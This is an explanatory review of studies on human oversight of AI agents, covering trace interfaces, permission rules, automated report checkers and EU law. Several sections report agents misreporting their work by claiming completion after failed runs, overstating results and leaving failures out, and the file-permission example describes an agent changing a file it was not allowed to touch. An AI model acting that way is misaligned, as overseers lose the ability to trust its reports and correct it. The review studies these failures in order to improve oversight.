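For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, agreed on a plan with it and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. This was workable partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. On longer tasks, a quick look is more likely to miss something.

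What developers see is restricted in several of the ways that affect other operators:

| What reaches the developer | What makes it restrictive | Kind of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Approval request | It shows one proposed action, while the reasons for it lie in earlier steps | Scattered |
| Trace (the record of steps, reasoning and results) | The few important events are spread among many routine ones | Scattered |
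| Code changes | They show the program's text, but not how it behaves when it runs | Hidden variable |
| Test results | A pass looks the same whether the code is correct or has a fault the tests don't cover | Lossy summary |
| Progress summary or final report | It condenses dozens of actions into a few statements | Lossy summary |

A developer who steps away also learns of a mistake only after the agent has built more work on it. The developer then acts indirectly, by writing instructions that the agent has to interpret. One of the developers found that correcting an agent partway through a task did not get it back on track, and that stopping it, rewriting the instructions and starting again worked better.

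To save time, several developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it then did. Operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with a valve light that showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. But one developer, who worked on software that other people relied on, read and approved every line.

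### When the system writes its own account

A gauge can mislead people, but engineers decide in advance what it measures, and operators can learn what its readings mean. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that researchers who study trust in automation assume somebody designed the display. An agent, by contrast, writes its own plan, commentary and final report.

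The reasoning behind a state observer is weaker when applied to an agent's reports. It requires a known relationship between the state and the readings, but no fixed rule connects an agent's work to its prose. If a report doesn't mention a failed test, the developer can't tell whether every test passed or the agent left the failure out. The log is more dependable because the software that runs the agent, not the agent itself, records each file opened and each command run.

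Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared plans, logs and final reports in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the actions. The researchers also had a language model try to infer from each report what kinds of action the agent had taken. It scored an average of 0.2, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

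A useful summary has to leave out most of the steps, such as every file an agent opened, so the 9.4% figure doesn't measure how much important information is missing. More worryingly, a thin report gave developers almost no warning of trouble. In sessions where they later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

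Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). This is partly a result of how they measured resemblance. When every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so a report can score as closer to the plan only if the agent departed from it. The finding is a reason to check reports against logs, but the correlation probably overstates how strongly reports tend to follow abandoned plans.

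### How often reports are wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection against the records of the work and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records showed.

They examined 339 such claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of the previous version. Users had to notice a problem for it to enter this set, so the subtlest errors are probably under-represented.

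Agents' claims of success seem to deserve more suspicion than their admissions of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

Agents mislead people much more often in some tests than in others. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a report that claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. But *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations short tasks in small projects and found that most never reported a job as done after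 taking a shortcut. This may be because small projects give an agent less to skip.

### Faults that pass the tests

Developers can check an agent's code as well as its report. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this by having 36 participants complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. In the remaining two, it failed the tests and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

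Participants readily identified the visible failures, since they had to pass the tests before moving on. But they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They were almost as confident when a defect survived as when they had fixed it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

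In all but six of the 71 tasks, people did some checking beyond the required tests. Many of them checked the wrong thing:

| How far the person got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
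| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to calculate what a customer owed, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays to support this kind of check, in which the operator compares the system with a relationship that must hold, but here the participants had to think of the relationship themselves.

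Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Performance improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions did. They checked about as often as before, but were better at recognising what their checks revealed.

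A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

The 39% figure does not measure how many faults developers miss at work. The researchers planted the defects, and the proportion fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. The experiment also did not test whether code written by a colleague would be just as hard to check. The confidence results are more troubling, because people who feel sure have no reason to check again.

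### Understanding code written with AI

Someone who writes a program learns how it works along the way. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how much of this knowledge people lose when an AI system helps. Their 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short program alone and another with an AI chat assistant, and read the description of a third without writing it. The researchers then planted errors in the two programs and in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participants to find them. The participants did not know this test was coming.

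| Program | Errors found | Time spent searching | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The estimates in the last column allow for differences between people and tasks. People needed about 22% less time per error in their own code than in AI-assisted code, although the true difference could plausibly be between 1% and 38%. They said they had recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted code. Even so, they understood the AI-assisted code much better than code they had never seen.

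For programs this small, the assistant was worth using. It cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, and finding errors later took only half a minute longer. This delay may be longer in a large system, where a developer has more to understand and may not return to the code for months. Participants who kept more of the assistant's code, or copied more of the task description into their requests, took longer to find errors.

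The assistant was a fairly small model that answered questions in a chat window, whereas an agent makes the changes itself and may leave the developer with less to do. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students who built a website with a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than students who used a chatbot.

In interviews after the experiment, all 33 participants whose answers the researchers could analyse said they generally understood generated code less well than their own. Ten admitted they had checked the AI-assisted program only superficially. One had stopped as soon as the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

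Professional developers describe the same temptation on a larger scale. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build coding agents and related tools, most of whom also use these agents in their own work. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but had to keep going. Lyu and colleagues call this comprehension debt, because developers accept working code now and put off understanding it.

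In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) use the broader term "cognitive debt" for the gap between what people understand about a system and what they need to understand to work on it. They reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. According to these accounts, the gap stays hidden while the software works and becomes apparent when somebody has to change or repair it. One writer contrasted a ten-minute repair by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does.

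The review cannot show how common such experiences are, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", which people worried about the problem are more likely to use. But the concern extends beyond people who write articles. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents named the erosion of their own understanding as a leading concern, and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review.

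### Does the job wear down the person doing it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the current design of agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them. Reviewing finished work misses some errors, they say, and nobody can test an agent in every situation beforehand, so people have to judge its actions while it works. To judge a request for approval, a person needs to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the action might lead to. The interface gives people a stream of these requests and more information than they can read. Many people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

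Bainbridge's argument about loss of practice in automated plants can be extended to agents. Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that those plants did not have. AI companies often train models on people's reactions to their output. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may unintentionally favour confident, simplified summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people to record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, and planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still alert. Employers could also schedule breaks and regular work without AI. They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the person has to keep up with a plan already under way.

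Their paper argues from earlier research and presents no new data, and the evidence supports some steps of the argument better than others. Dissanayake's participants often failed to examine what mattered even while actively checking, which fits the claim that having a person involved does not ensure oversight. The comprehension experiment supports the claim that people know less about work they have delegated, but knowing less about one program does not show that they have lost the ability to understand programs in general.

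Neither experiment lasted long enough to measure a decline in ability. Dissanayake's frequent users did not find fewer defects than the others, as they might have if heavy use of agents had already weakened their skills, but with only 36 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Participants improved in the second half of that experiment, which suggests that people can quickly get better at checking when they learn how their earlier work turned out. Nobody has yet shown that careless approvals make agents' summaries harder to oversee, and Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop only as a possibility.

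### Can tests and monitors do the job instead?

Some practitioners think people need not understand the details. One practitioner interviewed by Lyu and colleagues compared coding agents to compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. Early users distrusted compilers and wanted to check the machine code, but most programmers eventually stopped writing it. On this view, developers should maintain the specification and tests, and have an agent write the program again whenever it needs changing. Other developers already hand bugs they cannot understand back to an agent, then run tests to check that nothing else has broken.

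Tests would then record what developers otherwise have to keep in a mental model of the program. If the tests cover everything that matters, a developer can control the program by checking its results, as people control a thermostat without knowing how it works.

The best evidence for automated checking comes from Yang and colleagues, who built a detector that uses a language model to compare each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Such a detector can help because it processes the long logs that developers tend to skip.

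However, the detector checks whether an agent's report matches its work, so it can miss an agent that builds the wrong thing but describes it accurately. Tests can miss errors too. Every silent defect in Dissanayake's experiment passed the supplied tests, as did some of the real work that agents misreported. In Lyu and colleagues' interviews, 18 of the 20 builders said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good. Of the 80 practitioners Lyu's team surveyed, 54% considered handing maintenance back to AI an effective response to comprehension debt, the lowest rating for any of the 12 practices in the survey.

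The comparison with compilers is also weaker than it looks. A compiler translates a precise language by fixed rules, while an agent has to guess what an ambiguous request means. The model's supplier can change how the agent behaves even if the developer changes nothing. Tests can catch a wrong guess only if somebody has specified the correct result.

Still, the silent-defect experiment gives the opposing view some support. Checks against the task's requirements exposed 26 of the 28 defects that participants fixed. Someone who knew that a refund should cancel a charge could find the billing fault without reading the code line by line, and an automated test could have made the same check. Knowing what the program was supposed to do mattered a great deal, but programming skill also helped, and five people who had evidence of a defect in front of them did not recognise it.

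## Which interfaces help people oversee AI agents?

In small trials, mostly from 2026, redesigned interfaces have helped people find information about an agent's work faster and notice choices they had left to the agent. There is much less evidence that these redesigns help people catch an agent's mistakes, and one made people more confident when they missed mistakes.

### Shortening the trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that browses the web. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, short summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

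In the first study, participants used the existing trace and ran several tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, one of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. The hardest task was calculating how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, which 10 of 12 attempts got wrong. In six of those 10, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

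In the failed pizza order, according to the trace, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the trace recorded an action without confirming its result.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter formats in a second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" format gave a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, for example that a museum visitor would bring no guests. Participants judged three answers in each format, two of which were wrong.

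| Format | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Each format came with different tasks, so the formats alone may not explain the differences in results. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows a sensible plan without showing mistakes in carrying it out. With the specification, some people felt lost without an account of what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other formats.

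The final design therefore linked a specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking its icons highlighted the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this design and half with a copy of the existing trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

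| Measure | Existing trace | New design | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |

With so few people, the true effects on accuracy and speed could be zero, and the interval for confidence after a missed error only just excludes zero. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected when they used the existing trace.

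The new design also made doubt a less useful reason to check again. With the existing trace, people felt less sure when they missed an error than when they accepted a right answer. With the new design, they felt about equally sure in both cases.

The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the specifications by hand, following the agent's account even where it was false. The new design made the agent's claims easier to read but did not check them, so the interface showed a green tick even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

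### Finding facts and seeing how code fits together

Being able to read an agent's record faster is useful to someone who knows what to look for. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested AgentGUI, an interface that separates an agent's reasoning, actions and results, and shows how long each part of the work took. Eight people answered questions about two research runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the agent's standard dashboard.

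They also answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 80% with the dashboard. One person scored 50% with the dashboard, and the other seven averaged about 84%. The answers were all in the record, and people knew from the quiz where to look. The trial therefore shows that a good layout reduces the effort of finding information, but not whether people would notice that an agent had done the wrong thing.

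Developers who use coding agents worry about losing their understanding of the program. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tests an interface meant to address this. The interface draws the program as a graph, normally with no more than eight parts. Each part stands for something the program does, and arrows show how the parts work together. It also highlights whatever the agent has just changed. Sixteen developers, eight with the graph and eight with only a chat window, used the same coding agent to make three successive changes to a text-formatting program. All sixteen completed every task.

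Afterwards, the two groups did about equally well on a test of how their new features worked, with median scores of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16. Each group earned 44 points in total, but the graph group earned 37 of them for explaining how components were related, compared with 27 for the chat group. The chat group was better at saying exactly where something was in the code. It also slowed down more as the project grew, taking a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, compared with 0.4 minutes for the graph group.

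The results are tentative because the groups were small and only an AI model scored the test. Even with the graph, all eight people who used it admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. They mostly used it to see where things were, gave their instructions through the chat, and wanted tests or a line-by-line comparison of the code to judge whether a change was right. The graph has one advantage over an agent's report, which is that a separate AI model draws it from the code itself, although that model can still misdescribe the program.

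### Choices that nobody asked about

A person can check every step of an agent's work and still not notice that it answered the wrong question. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of a class trip to an aquarium. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and finds the residents' price. The price matches the website, so the teacher sees nothing wrong until the class arrives and has to pay a surcharge.

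Interrupting the teacher about every such choice would defeat the purpose of delegating. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, University of Toronto and Google DeepMind, 2026) instead presents a panel called Sidecar, which sits next to the agent's chat. While the agent works, another AI model lists decisions that the user's request left open, along with ideas the user might want to explore. For example, someone building a tool for planning shared meals might see which formula the agent had chosen for the number of dishes.

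Sixteen participants did one 15-minute task with Sidecar and one without, making either short videos or small web tools. While waiting for the agent, they spent 13% of the time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. They rated several aspects of the work from 1 to 7:

| Median rating | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2 | 5 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 |
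| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4 | 6 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |

Six participants said they had discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was working and they could still stop it. However, the trial did not count the unwanted decisions that people missed, and five participants said their interest was partly due to novelty. Which decisions are worth showing also depends on the person. One designer did not want details of an algorithm but did want to know where the agent had got its spacing and fonts.

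The path-map study, from the University of Washington, measured people's judgement directly. Its 48 participants, who knew some statistics, considered one question about whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and another about fights between groups of capuchin monkeys. Analysts can defend several ways of analysing each set of data, and the results range from negative to positive. Participants gave estimates before and after looking at AI-generated analyses. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other they saw three or nine analyses, with a grid of the choices behind each.

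The researchers calculated how much weight people gave to an extreme result:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate).

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. Seeing several analyses reduced the weight by about 0.28, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41, and brought people's final estimates closer to the median of all the analyses. Participants rarely thought of specific alternatives by themselves. Looking at several analyses took over two minutes longer and felt harder. Nine analyses may have helped slightly more than three, but the evidence was inconclusive.

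This is stronger evidence than the ratings of Sidecar, because it shows that people reached different conclusions. However, the experiment tested the worst case for a single analysis, and an agent that returned a typical result would mislead people less. The experiment also drew its alternatives from a set that expert analysts had prepared. A working agent would have to find its own, and if it overlooked the question of where the children live, the teacher would see a map that omitted that question, just as a pruned fault tree omits possible causes.

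Other researchers have built similar displays for longer projects. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a research run as a tree of the directions an agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. In one example, a researcher returns in the morning to 46 experiments and 166 reports, and needs to know that the agent's scoring method discarded partly correct answers. In a trial, 14 researchers said that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the review less demanding than a standard workspace with the same transcript and files. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a coding tool that keeps an editable list of design decisions and links them to tests. Ten participants said it helped them keep track of what they had decided. These reactions are promising, but people who used the redesigned trace also felt better informed about answers that were wrong.

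### Plans, approvals and rules

An interface can also influence what an agent does. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements that differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they followed it. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but these arrangements did not improve people's ability to correct a visible problematic action to the same extent. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgement.

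In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether setting rules in advance solves this problem, since nobody then has to recognise the moment. The study's 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on an AI model to review them. A third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

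People who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than people with automated review. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most of the decisions came back to them later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, people had approved 133 when asked and had allowed only 15 in advance. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the time saved was not clearly more than the time spent writing rules.

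### Why a plant is easier to display

Ecological interface design relies on designers knowing a system's constraints and on sensors measuring the variables in those constraints. An AI agent's task often meets neither condition.

A leaking tank upsets the mass balance whatever caused the leak. Some agent tasks can be checked in a similar way. If an agent copies 12,000 customer records into a new database, that database should contain 12,000 records. If it buys office supplies, the amount that leaves the account should equal the total on the receipts. But this kind of check can't detect that an agent has planned a dull holiday or left an important study out of a literature review.

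An agent's user also gets less independent readings than a plant operator does. A level gauge works the same way whatever the controller is doing, but much of what an agent's user sees is text the agent wrote. *CURA* (2026) reports on an agent that tried 361 tasks on a desktop computer. The agent claimed success in 90% of its failed runs and declared failure in none of them. Plant instruments can mislead too, as Three Mile Island showed. But engineers can fit a sensor that measures a valve's true position, while no sensor can measure what a user meant by an ambiguous request.

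Industrial designers can also draw a display once and keep it, because the pipes stay where they are. An agent may take a different route through every task, so each run needs a newly filled-in display. In these trials, a researcher sometimes did this by hand, as with the redesigned trace, and an AI model sometimes did it, as with Sidecar and Vibe-GUIDE. The quality of a model's display depends on how well the model interprets the run. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of this ability, which measures whether automated monitors can find important choices that users never saw and point to the evidence for them.

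Two lessons from industry still apply to AI agents. A display should show a relationship that ought to hold, so that a person can see when it doesn't. Its readings should come from something the agent does not control.

### A check that does not rely on the agent

A list of permitted files makes such a display possible for a coding agent. Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct the date format on invoices and allows it to change two files, `invoice.py` and `test_invoice.py`. Call this set *A*. Before the agent starts, a separate program saves a copy of the whole project. When the agent finishes, the program compares every file with the copy and puts those that differ into a set *C*. If the agent kept to its instructions, every changed file is an allowed file:

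*C* ⊆ *A*.

Now suppose the program finds changes in `invoice.py`, `test_invoice.py` and `payments.py`. The files in *C* that are not in *A* are

*C* − *A* = {`payments.py`}.

The display could list the allowed files on the left and the changed files on the right, with a line joining each match. `payments.py` would appear on the right with no line, even if the agent truthfully reported that the dates are correct and all the tests pass. The unmatched file is like the residual in a state observer, because it shows a difference between what should have happened and what did. The developer could notice the change without having foreseen what might go wrong with payments.

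A weaker version of this check uses the agent's log. When an agent reported that it had not changed a certain file, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted the claim as supported if no action in the log touched that file. Comparing the files themselves is safer, because a command can change a file without naming it.

The check works only if the agent cannot alter the saved copy or the list. Somebody also has to write the list, and Yan's participants mostly avoided firm rules. The right repair may need an extra file, so the developer still has to look at the change. A wrong change inside `invoice.py` would pass the check, just as the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the tests. To catch it, the developer would need another constraint, such as a list of sample dates and how each should appear.

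Comparing files also doesn't show emails or payments, and by the time anyone looked, it would be too late to stop them. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and can hold or block an action before it happens. The program uses an AI model to sort tools by what they can do. On 100 tools it had not seen before, its main label agreed with human judges 90% of the time. Because it reads only each tool's description, a tool with a misleading description could get past its checks.

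Even a very simple constraint can be useful. AgentGUI includes an AI "manager" that breaks a task into criteria and looks for evidence in the agent's files as well as its transcript. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a task in which agents had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's records. After one round of the manager's comments, the completion rate rose from 44% to 78% with one small model and from 92% to 98% with the largest. The experiment measured only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right, which is harder to verify.

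### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes oversight interfaces a legal matter for some systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
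- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The article covers high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or mark exams, so it does not cover an ordinary coding agent. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and education. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as lifts.

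Article 14 does not prescribe a specific display. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's work afterwards is not enough if an irreversible action, such as a payment or an email to a third party, would leave an unacceptable risk. The provider would need to add requests for confirmation, ways to undo actions where possible, and limits that the organisation using the agent can adjust. While an action awaits approval, the system should pause only the steps that depend on it. For example, an agent waiting for permission to send an invoice could keep sorting receipts.

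Such features would give people a chance to intervene, but Yan's participants approved most of the unwanted actions that went through. Providers would have to count the errors people catch with an interface to know whether it supports effective oversight, since people's confidence is a poor guide.

Oversight also has to be work that a person can keep doing well. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), 12 people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously.
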